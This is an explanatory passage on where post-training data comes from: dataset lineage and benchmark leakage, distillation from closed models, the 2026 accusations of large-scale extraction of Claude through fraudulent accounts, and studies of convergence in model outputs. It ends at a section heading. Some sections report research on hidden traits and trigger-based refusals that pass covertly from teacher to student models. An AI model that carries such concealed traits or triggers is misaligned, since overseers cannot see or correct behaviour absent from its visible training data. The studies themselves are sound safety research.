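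Developers who use the UltraFeedback dataset train their models on GPT-4's judgments. Djuhera and colleagues write that its makers took prompts from collections such as Google's FLAN and from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. GPT-4 then scored replies to these prompts for following instructions, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Sometimes two replies to a prompt got the same score, and the choice between them was arbitrary. Because OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on human preferences, a model tuned on UltraFeedback indirectly learns some of those preferences.

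In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera and colleagues used a language model to sort the prompts in four general preference datasets by type. About half of UltraFeedback's prompts ask for information. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each make up 2 to 6 percent of each dataset, so developers who rely on this data give their models little guidance about what people want from such tasks.

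A separate reward model ranked responses differently from GPT-4 in 20 to 30 percent of UltraFeedback's comparisons. The rate was similar for HelpSteer, a smaller dataset scored by more than 1,000 human annotators. So replacing GPT-4 with people would not necessarily make shared preference data more consistent, though HelpSteer's rate also depends on how the researchers turned its scores into comparisons.

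People also combine preference datasets, and some information is lost when they do. The comparisons for Tülu 3 came from more than seven smaller collections, including UltraFeedback, but the records lack the detailed labels that would make them easy to analyse or reuse selectively. When Djuhera and colleagues built their own mixture, UltraMix, from Tülu 3's data, UltraFeedback and three other datasets, they had to remove many duplicates because Tülu 3's data and UltraFeedback overlapped so much.

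### Tracing 83 datasets to their sources

Li, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Roots*, did for datasets what family trees do for models. The team, based mainly at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, started with 83 popular post-training datasets for general conversation, mathematics, programming and science. It then worked backwards:

1. Software finds the dataset's page on Hugging Face, along with any linked papers, blog posts and code.
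2. Language models read these documents and list the datasets that the creators actually used, leaving out those they only mention or test on. For each one, the models record the supporting text and a confidence rating.
3. Another language model merges different names for the same dataset. The system drops any supposed source that came out later than the dataset built from it, and experts check the uncertain cases.
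4. The process repeats for every source it finds, until it reaches datasets with no known source or from before 2020.

Tracing the 83 datasets back to their sources produced a network of 430 datasets with 971 links between them. Mathematics datasets depend heavily on a few collections. Nineteen other datasets draw directly on MATH and 14 on GSM8K, both of which developers also use as tests. Among general datasets, seven draw directly on FLAN and six on Stanford's Alpaca. An OpenAI model generated Alpaca's answers in early 2023, so anyone who copies those answers is still training on that model's output.

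An earlier study from the same laboratory, *OpenDataArena* (2025), started from 70 datasets and found 411 datasets with 941 links. Both studies used nearly the same method, so their similar totals do not independently confirm each other. Their other results differ considerably. Li and colleagues report that general datasets have an average depth of 1.05 links and mathematics datasets 2.92, and conclude that general data grows by gathering many sources while mathematics data grows by repeated refinement. *OpenDataArena* reports averages of 4.83 for general datasets and 5.18 for mathematics. One possible reason is that the earlier study averaged over popular datasets and the later one over everything in the network, including the original sources. Either way, the contrast between the two fields depends a lot on how it is measured.

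### Duplicates and leaked test questions

Creators who don't know a dataset's sources may add the same material twice. Fast-Math-R1-SFT, a mathematics dataset, includes both OpenR1-Math-220k and Light-R1-SFTData, which already contained material from OpenR1-Math-220k. As a result, 5.3 percent of its records are redundant. Seventeen of the 83 datasets had redundancy above 1 percent.

The dataset with the highest duplicate rate was open-instruct-v1, at 46.5 percent. Li and colleagues attribute this to its creator's adding the *Self-Instruct* data both directly and through Alpaca. That can't be the whole explanation, because the count includes only records with identical instructions, inputs and answers. For Alpaca, the Stanford team took only 175 starting tasks from *Self-Instruct* and had OpenAI's model write new tasks and answers. The count is easier to trust than the explanation because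 it is a simple text match. The case also shows a weakness of lineage records, which link two datasets whether one contributed a full copy or only a handful of examples to the other.

Test questions spread in the same way, and training on them can make a model look better than it is. Li and colleagues found questions from five benchmarks in 19 datasets. The table shows one lineage, which starts with the 799 questions in TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to solve problems.

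| Dataset | Recorded source of the questions | Questions found |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Platypus | TheoremQA | 564 (71%) |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | Open-Platypus | 498 (62%) |
| AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled | OpenHermes-2.5 | 371 (46%) |

Open-Platypus used TheoremQA as one of its sources, so TheoremQA's questions became training data. In November 2023, the developer Teknium released OpenHermes-2.5, which combined 19 sources, including Open-Platypus. In May 2025, another team used OpenHermes-2.5 as one of 19 sources for AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled. If the questions came only by this route, OpenHermes-2.5 kept about 88 percent of them and AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled kept 74 percent. Nearly half of TheoremQA ended up in AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled without its team having to choose TheoremQA as a source.

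Another branch runs from OpenHermes-2.5 through two more collections to ScaleDiff-Math. The researchers list this path but do not report a count of leaked questions for ScaleDiff-Math. Their method counts only exact matches, so it would miss any questions that developers had reworded.

Leaks can also distort comparisons between datasets. *OpenDataArena* fine-tuned the same base models on different datasets and ranked the results. AM-Thinking-v1-Distilled came first in mathematics for both Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, and second and third in programming. But the later study found that this dataset contains 29 percent of Omni-MATH, one of the nine mathematics tests in the ranking, and 45 of the 101 questions checked from LiveCodeBench, which also counted towards the programming scores. Its lead is therefore less certain than the ranking suggests, though the dataset may still be very good, since most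 of the mathematics tests were different ones.

The effect of a leak also depends on the answers that accompany the test questions in the training data. UltraFeedback contains 811 of TruthfulQA's 817 questions, but with several models' replies instead of the official answers. Djuhera and colleagues found that DPO on UltraFeedback raised a Llama model's TruthfulQA score from 46.8 to 50.3, while DPO on a dataset of only computer code raised it to 56.2. The comparison is not a clean experiment, because some later versions of UltraFeedback may leave out the test questions. It does suggest that finding a test question in the training data gives reason to distrust a score but doesn't show how wrong it is.

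### Are new sources running out?

Among general datasets with no recorded source, the study found 41 that appeared in 2024 and only 5 in 2025. Li and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that developers have nearly stopped collecting new general material. Over the same period, the number of mathematics datasets built from earlier ones rose from 18 to 33.

If developers are recycling the same general data, new models will have fewer independent sources of prompts and answers, and old preferences and errors will last longer. But the method probably exaggerates the fall, because it finds a source only if it is one of the 83 starting datasets or somebody has already used it in a dataset that leads to one of them. A collection from 2025 had much less time to be noticed and reused than one from 2024. Repeating the count in a few years could find many more sources from 2025.

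Measurements by Li and colleagues suggest that a dataset's size is a poor guide to its variety. They combined 31 original sources and removed duplicates, which left a dataset of 570,000 instructions. They measured its variety with the Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct kinds of item a collection contains. Their dataset scored 452, while Tülu 3's instruction data, with 939,000 examples, scored 376. OpenThoughts3, a set of 1.2 million reasoning examples, scored 133. Li and colleagues didn't report training a model on their dataset, so its practical value is unknown.

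### What the records miss

Public repositories contain little information about private use. A company can download a model once, fine-tune it and serve millions of customers without uploading anything, and a hobbyist may download ten models without running any. Closed assistants such as ChatGPT do not appear in these records, however many people use them.

Many public models also lack a recorded parent. Cebrian found that about 60 percent of models for images and text had none. Many such models combine an existing language model with an image-processing network, so at least some of those without a recorded parent have one that their uploaders did not name. Laufer and colleagues could count only the links that uploaders recorded. They also had to treat two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen1.5 as the start of separate families, because neither came from the other's weights.

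That last limit makes family trees especially poor at tracking methods. Hugging Face's Zephyr and Ai2's Tülu 2 shared a DPO learning rate, a preference dataset and some staff. But Zephyr started from a Mistral model and Tülu 2 from Llama 2, so a family tree based on weights doesn't connect them.

Li and colleagues could likewise trace only the dataset sources that creators had documented, and they note that some creators may hide a source on purpose. Someone who trains on a closed model's replies against its owner's rules has a clear motive to hide where the data came from.

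## Training on another developer's model outputs

A company that sells access to a closed model can keep its weights, data and methods private, but it has to give customers the model's replies. Another developer can save those replies and train its own model on them. In this process, called distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. The student can pick up behaviour that took the teacher's developer months of post-training to produce, even if the student's developer never learns how that training worked.

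Google researchers introduced the original method in 2015. The student learns to match all the probabilities that the teacher gives to the next token, by minimising

loss = − [ T(v₁) log S(v₁) + T(v₂) log S(v₂) + … ]

T(v) and S(v) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token v, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is lowest when the two sets of probabilities match. Lambert explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that companies selling access to their models don't give customers the information this method needs. Outsiders usually have only the text the model generates, so they train on it with the ordinary instruction-tuning loss.

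Each sampled reply carries less information than the probabilities behind it. Suppose a teacher model answers a certain prompt directly 70 percent of the time, asks a question 25 percent of the time and refuses 5 percent of the time. The probabilities show all three options, but each reply shows only one, so a developer would need about 20 replies to see a refusal.

Developers can use another developer's model as a teacher in several ways. They can train their own model on the teacher's final answers, as the teams behind Alpaca and Vicuna did. They can include the reasoning that the teacher writes out before its answer. They can also run preference training on the teacher's judgments of other models' replies, as the Zephyr team did with GPT-4's scores.

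### Imitating final answers

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested whether cheap copies of ChatGPT had nearly caught up with it, as many people believed in early 2023. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and two sizes of Llama on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. On 255 new prompts, about 70 crowdworkers rated roughly 70 percent of the fine-tuned models' replies as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

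Tests whose questions have correct answers gave a very different result. The table shows the models' scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions answerable from Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 31.

| Training data | Llama, 7 billion parameters | Llama, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Factual questions and answers by ChatGPT | 22 | 27 |

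Copying one skill was much easier than copying everything ChatGPT could do. Training on broad conversations made both models worse at this test. For the narrower dataset, the team took ten questions and answers from the benchmark's validation set and had ChatGPT generate 6,000 similar ones. Training on this data closed 7 points of the larger student model's 11-point gap with ChatGPT.

The student models, which were trained on ChatGPT's outputs, had mainly learned its style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned Llama also gave a list 13 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for the student with the most training data and 83 percent for a second reply from ChatGPT itself. GPT-4 judged 98 percent of that student's replies to have an authoritative tone, compared with 57 percent for untuned Llama. In one example, a student explained a machine learning method in the same layout as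 ChatGPT, but the explanation was completely wrong. Crowdworkers without expert knowledge could easily miss such errors.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, and that a better base model helps far more than extra imitation data. They also thought that a company whose only advantage was its fine-tuning data was easier to copy than one with a strong base model. However, they studied only final answers and fairly weak student models, and did not test ChatGPT as a judge for preference training.

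### Imitating written reasoning

Later experiments with reasoning data were more favourable to distillation. *Why Can Distillation Work with Limited Resources?* describes a student model trained on fewer than 920 examples. It reasoned better than its base model and even than models trained by reinforcement learning alone. It also used logical connectives and human-sounding words much more often than either.

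Olmo 3 Think is a larger-scale example of this. It reached most of its final score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition after instruction tuning alone, which mostly used reasoning written by Alibaba's and DeepSeek's models.

These results are compatible with the 2023 findings. A worked solution shows a procedure that the student model can reuse on other problems, whereas a fact about a film star helps with only one question. The base models of 2025 had also seen far more mathematics than the first Llama models, so a few hundred examples could bring out an ability they already had, though so few could hardly supply missing knowledge.

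Training on a teacher model's reasoning also makes reinforcement learning easier to start. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt in a group fails. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1 percent chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight. If the teacher's examples raise its success rate to one in ten, that chance becomes 57 percent.

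*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a researcher at the AI developer Zyphra, describes this "cold start" as the main use of distilled data. It says the large improvements then come from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, which another model's text cannot replace. It also says the cold start is optional, since DeepSeek's R1-Zero learned to reason without one.

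### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them. They called this *subliminal learning*. In their main experiments, they

1. gave a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls,
2. had this teacher continue lists of numbers,
3. removed any reply that was not in the required format,
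4. fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers, and
5. asked the student to name its favourite animal.

The student named the owl about 60 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent before training. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the format filter removed 23 to 38 percent of the number data, and that traits also passed through code and written reasoning. Most attempts to pass on a trait failed when the teacher and student came from different base models.

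A short calculation suggests why the shared starting point matters. Let the original parameters be θ₀, and suppose that the trait moved the teacher a small distance d, to θ₀ + d. For any input, let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the parameters into a change in the model's output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd. One training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by about ηJᵀJd, where η is a small positive number. The amount of this movement in the teacher's direction is proportional to

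d · ( η Jᵀ J d ) = η ‖ J d ‖²

This can't be negative, so the step moves the student towards the teacher, or at least not away from it, whatever the input is about. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind. The argument doesn't apply to a student built on another base model, because that student doesn't start at θ₀. Real training takes many steps on sampled text, so the calculation explains why the effect is possible but doesn't guarantee its size.

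Follow-up work has found a broader effect than the first experiments suggested. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* trained chains of student models, each on the outputs of the one before. If the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly in later ones. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) gave a Qwen model preferences for 30 colours and found that students also became more likely to name related colours. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also cites a 2026 finding that a trait can pass between models with different architectures when the training text is ordinary language instead of numbers.

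The condition that both models share a base model holds when a company distils its own large model into a smaller version with the same starting weights, or when two outside teams build on the same downloadable model. It would not normally hold when a Chinese developer trains its own base model on Claude's replies, so any traits would have to pass through the content and wording of those replies.

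### Refusals and other safety behaviour

A model can learn another model's caution by training on its ordinary conversations. Gudibande and colleagues gave their models prompts that tend to draw offensive text. The more ChatGPT data a model had trained on, the less toxic its output was, because it had learned to decline as ChatGPT did. Developers who trained on ChatGPT's everyday conversations therefore got some of the benefit of OpenAI's safety training without collecting any preference comparisons.

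Rarer behaviour is harder to copy from text. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) used teacher models that refused almost every time a hidden trigger appeared. Students inherited little of this behaviour when trained on the teachers' sampled text, but could inherit much more when trained on the teachers' probabilities. Behaviour related to benchmarks transferred more easily, even through lists of numbers.

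Ordinary refusals depend on context too. An assistant should refuse to help with a weapon but answer most questions about chemistry. If a developer copies only programming sessions, the data will contain few refusals for the student model to learn from.

Correct answers to harmless questions can also shift a student's judgment. In *Imprinting* (2026), researchers trained students on different teachers' correct answers to the same reasoning and knowledge questions, then tested them on decisions where a practical objective conflicted with human welfare. The students all gained ability, but their decisions shifted towards safety or towards pragmatism depending on the teacher. Checking the training answers for errors would not have revealed this difference. Developers may also miss it after training because, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*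 (2026) points out, evaluations of distilled models usually measure how well the student performs tasks.

These experiments bear on OpenAI's claim to Congress, reported in Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*, that safeguards often disappear when someone copies a model's capabilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) likewise describes distilled models as unlikely to keep the safeguards against uses such as bioweapons development.

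The claim is plausible for student models that copy only coding or tool use, but the announcement gives no test results to support it. The toxicity results are evidence against it for students that copy general conversation, though avoiding offensive text is much easier than refusing dangerous help. The student's developer can also add or remove refusals in later training.

### What providers' terms forbid

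OpenAI's terms restrict using its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's restrict training competing systems without permission, according to *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. The investigation adds that distillation itself is not illegal. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies.

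A developer who breaks such terms has breached a contract, and other laws could apply in some cases. Toner (2026) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* that copying might count as acquiring trade secrets by improper means if it allowed a developer to recreate a competitor's training data. Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

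Providers have enforced their terms selectively. Academics and builders of small open models worried about the terms in 2022 and 2023, but according to Lambert, no provider has acted against any of them. Toner says research use is largely accepted if the resulting model won't compete commercially. The terms therefore did little to stop the open projects of those years. The 2026 dispute concerns large companies whose models do compete with their teacher models.

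### The American accusations

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. In a February 2026 memo to the House select committee on China, it accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). OpenAI has a commercial interest in the dispute, since it charges for its best models while DeepSeek gives its models away.

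Later that month, Anthropic published a more detailed accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had conducted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, it accused operators linked to Alibaba of another 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts. Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* describes the letter containing that accusation, which Reuters saw. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

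| Company | Exchanges alleged | Abilities the company allegedly sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers on political topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning and tool use by agents, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Reasoning by agents, software engineering, long tasks |

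Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used all three forms of distillation by collecting Claude's answers, having it write out the reasoning behind finished replies, and having it grade replies against written criteria, so that Claude served as a reward model. DeepSeek also allegedly asked Claude for acceptable ways to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its own models to avoid censored topics. If so, DeepSeek used Claude to produce behaviour that Anthropic had never intended. Because the student's developer chooses the prompts, it has considerable control over which of the teacher's behaviours the student copies.

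Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence, partly from account records and sometimes with confirmation from other firms. Outsiders can't check this. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from SCSP, an American policy organisation that wants stronger protection against the practice, describes the figures as allegations by Anthropic that nobody has independently verified. The figures are also counts of conversations, and a developer may discard most of those it collects.

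Anthropic has more than one interest in this dispute. It supports American limits on chip exports to China and argues that the campaigns strengthen the case for them. It says that without knowing about the campaigns, people would mistake Chinese progress for proof that the limits don't work. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, connects the dispute with Anthropic's plans to go public, since investors will want to know how easily rivals can copy its models.

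The US government took up the accusations in April. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* describes a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy. Kratsios blamed groups based mostly in China, promised to share intelligence with American companies, and argued that copying could remove guardrails meant to keep a model "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". A day earlier, a House committee had advanced a bill that would require the government to list the companies responsible and allow it to impose sanctions on them.

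In September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy. They alleged that Moonshot had used 18 American models and that DeepSeek had used versions of Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok 4 to generate training data for R1 and a later model. Grok 4 came out about six months after R1, so it can't have been used to train the original R1.

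The advisory is a stronger statement than the companies' own, but the government that issued it is also defending its chip controls. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, a Just Security article that discusses the April measures and favours sanctions, noted that the debate had so far rested on disclosures by the targeted companies. It acknowledged that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any particular Chinese laboratory.

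### The Chinese replies

China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. In *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Chen and Li (2026) quote a spokesperson who called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened to retaliate against any sanctions. Chen and Li, who write for the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, add that the advisory gave no evidence. Beijing has an interest in protecting its companies from sanctions, and the ministry's argument does not address the alleged breaches of contract.

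Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, a US official told Reuters. They made no firm commitments.

In the same month, Beijing accused American firms of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). American developers do this, and Ai2 did so openly with Olmo 3. *America's Open-Model Paradox*, by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, gives the example of Thinking Machines, an American laboratory that used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin the instruction tuning of its own model. These Chinese models were open-weight, released by their developers for others to use, while the American complaint concerns closed models and customers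 who allegedly hid their identities.

The best public evidence of how Chinese developers use other developers' models comes from their own documents. Reuters reviewed more than 300 papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government records for a November 2026 report. In one 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages to train a Qwen model. In 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write and refine training material in languages other than Chinese. In a 2026 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong and the delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to write plans for teams of programming agents.

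Reuters concluded that distillation had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. The researchers had no reason to invent their accounts, so these are more reliable than a competitor's accusations. But the accounts describe particular projects and don't show how much the companies' leading models depend on American output. The government documents encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but contain no instruction to copy American models.

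### How much distillation contributes

The same US official told Reuters that Washington sees industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Independent analysts mostly agree with the second view. Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helped but was unlikely to be the sole or even the primary factor. It can speed up or replace some stages of development, such as creating training data, but it can't produce a whole model. The American think tank CNAS (2026) lists it as one of three ways China tries to overcome its shortage of computing power, along with industrial espionage and obtaining more chips or access to them. Chan, testifying to the House select committee on China, also presented it as one of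 several responses to scarce computing power.

Lambert roughly estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected 150 to 400 billion tokens if each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000. This would be enough to improve a model's post-training noticeably, since Olmo 3 used about 20 billion for instruction tuning. At the same rate, DeepSeek would have collected less than 4 billion tokens, which Lambert considered negligible. He did not think distillation was a crucial factor for any of the three companies.

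Lambert acknowledges that the number of tokens is only a crude guide to their effect on training. Some teacher models unexpectedly make a student model worse. A small, well-chosen set of examples can also help a lot, as it did for the student model trained on fewer than 920 reasoning examples. Using a model as a judge likewise produces little text compared with its possible effect on training.

In its blog post, Zyphra goes further than Lambert and argues that losing access to American models would not greatly slow Chinese developers. American laboratories pay experts, through companies such as Scale and Surge, to write out their reasoning, and China has experts who could do the same work. By this account, Chinese companies copy models mainly because it is cheaper. Expert reasoning and model outputs are comparable as training data, but only the experts agreed to provide theirs.

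Sceptics have interests too. Zyphra trains on other models' output, as its researcher says in the post, and Lambert has helped build open models the same way. Interconnects also signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July that asked policymakers not to confuse distillation with misappropriation. Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed as well, but Anthropic did not. Many signatories build on open-weight models or sell the chips and cloud services that run them. Supporters of open models fear that treating distillation as theft would lead to restrictions even on independently built models, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026).

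The letter also condemns unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models, which makes OpenAI's signature less contradictory than it looks. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters that stopping distillation was ultimately a technical question, according to Semafor's *OpenAI’s Brockman says distillation is a technical problem*.

The timing of Chinese progress gives some reason to doubt the strongest American claims. On an index combining more than 50 benchmarks, the best American model led the best Chinese one by about 26 points in September 2023 but only 3 in January 2025, according to SCSP's reading of a chart by the research group Epoch AI. The lead then grew to about 9 points by November 2025. The September advisory dates the Chinese campaigns from at least late 2024, by which time most of the narrowing had happened. But Chinese developers may have trained on ChatGPT's replies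 before then, and SCSP cautions that benchmark scores can't be used to separate the effects of copying and Chinese engineering.

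## Tests of whether behaviour and safeguards spread with the methods

Assistants from different developers often give similar answers, but a shared training method is only one possible reason. Their base models learned from many of the same web pages. The developers may also have fine-tuned on the same public datasets, trained on outputs from the same teacher model or hired raters with similar tastes. Separating these causes requires a controlled experiment, because comparing finished assistants only measures how similar they are.

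| Possible cause | An experiment that could isolate it |
|---|---|
| Common web text | Look for the behaviour in the base model, before post-training |
| Common fine-tuning data | Train one base model with one method on different datasets |
| Distillation | Train copies of one base model on different teachers' replies to the same prompts |
| Similar raters | Have different groups judge the same replies, then train a copy on each group's choices |
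| The method | Train one base model on the same data with different methods |

Few researchers can run all of these. Many instead use open projects such as Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, whose developers released a version of the model after each training stage.

### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested more than 70 models on requests with no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They took 100 requests from real chatbot conversations and collected 50 replies to each from every model. Software from OpenAI turned each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. For two such lists u and v, the similarity score is

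similarity = ( u · v ) / ( ‖u‖ ‖v‖ )

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when the replies have nothing in common.

For the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity between two different models' replies ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.82 with one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". Replies from a single model were more alike, with an average similarity above 0.8 79 percent of the time.

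Any two sensible replies to the same request share a topic and a language, and often a length, which helps explain why these scores are so far above the 0.1 to 0.2 that is usual for replies to unrelated requests. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared replies that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these replies was 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the team identified different ideas. The lower end of the range between developers is thus about what one would expect from models with different ideas.

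Some convergence remains after this correction. Between 20 and 32 percent of the different-idea pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 percent of same-model pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model record what each metaphor compared time to. A river appeared in 90 percent of 2,150 replies from 43 open-weight models, and in 81 percent of 750 replies from 15 newer models by Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. However, time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have compared it to a river since antiquity. The team tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that language models had written most of them.

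Other studies compare models with people. Wenger and Kenett, as described in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), found that models' answers to standard creativity tasks were much more alike than people's. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) reports that different models' ratings of classroom teaching agreed more with one another than with expert observers' ratings. In both cases, the models were more alike than the task required.

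Models could also become alike by separately becoming more like people, since models moving towards the same human pattern would tend to move towards each other. In *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked 77 open-weight models which of two objects was more similar to a third. Instruction-tuned models came closer to human judgments than the others. The study didn't measure how similar the models were to each other.

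### Variety after each training stage

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared versions of Olmo 3 built from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. They collected 16 replies to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the replies differed in meaning. The table shows how much of the base model's variety was left after each training stage.

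| Version | After instruction tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | 93% |

Think and Instruct went through the same three kinds of training but lost variety at different stages, probably because their data differed. Think's demonstrations came from only two teacher models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. The comparison is imperfect because Ai2 built Instruct on top of Think's instruction-tuned version. Instruct regained some of the variety that Think had lost, so a developer can partly reverse the loss with broader data.

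RL-Zero kept most of its variety because it was trained without demonstrations or preferences, but judges preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, compared with over 97 percent for the other two versions. Some of the variety that training removes consists of wrong answers. On one programming test, only 38 percent of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted correct answers alone.

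Models that each give less varied answers could still differ from one another, since each could settle on a different favourite. Fortier, Chen and West (2026) offer an explanation of why models often settle on the same one in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*. They fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors, none of which used the topics or comparisons they planned to test. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. On four topics it had a clear favourite, which it must have learned in pretraining.

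The team next added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor was already the model's first choice, it appeared in 48 to 92 percent of replies. When it was the model's sixth choice, it appeared in only 1 to 12 percent. After training on one example comparing time to a sandwich, the model still described time as a river. It took five to seven copies of an unusual metaphor to change the answer.

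For metaphors, then, the common answer seems to come from pretraining, and instruction tuning makes the model give it more often. Distillation may still have contributed, because the web text used to train Llama 3.1 could have included ChatGPT's writing. A base model trained before ChatGPT's release would be a better test of whether it did.

*The Alignment Tax* (2026) attributes the lack of variety in models' answers more directly to post-training. It compared the base and finished versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 200 questions, with ten answers per question from each. Software sorted the base model's answers to each question into 9.3 groups on average, and the finished model's into 3.6. But the software grouped answers by shared word pairs, so it could count two wordings of one idea as different answers. The base model's answers may have contained fewer distinct ideas than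 the count suggests.

### Default collapse

*What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) uses the term *default collapse* for a model that nearly always expresses one viewpoint when nobody specifies one. Such a model can still be useful if it expresses other viewpoints on request, and the paper measures that ability separately.

They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave it open. The questions cover six cultural contrasts, such as individual choice against duty to a group. For each contrast, the team trained one copy of a model towards one side and another copy towards the other. They used

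- instruction tuning on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4,
- DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and
- RLHF on Llama 3.1.

All three methods produced default collapse. With instruction tuning, the models were already choosing the trained side on nearly every new question early in the first pass through the data. The preference extended to work and family, two subjects left out of training, and to answers in the models' own words.

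With more training, the models also got worse at answering from the opposing viewpoint when instructed to. They usually failed because they couldn't identify which answer matched the requested viewpoint, and only a small share of the failures were refusals. Training the final Llama models to match answers with viewpoints raised their success at following either viewpoint from near zero to over 90 percent. Their default viewpoint stayed mostly the same, so a developer can give a model a firm default without removing its ability to answer from other viewpoints.

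Dierking and colleagues used the same method and base model but got opposite defaults by reversing the training answers. Two developers could therefore use the same algorithms and still produce assistants that disagree. If their assistants agree, the more likely cause is similar data or a similar starting model, with the method strengthening the shared preference. However, the researchers deliberately used one-sided training data and ran each setup only once, so the results don't show how far any released assistant has collapsed.

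### How comparisons can reward agreement and length

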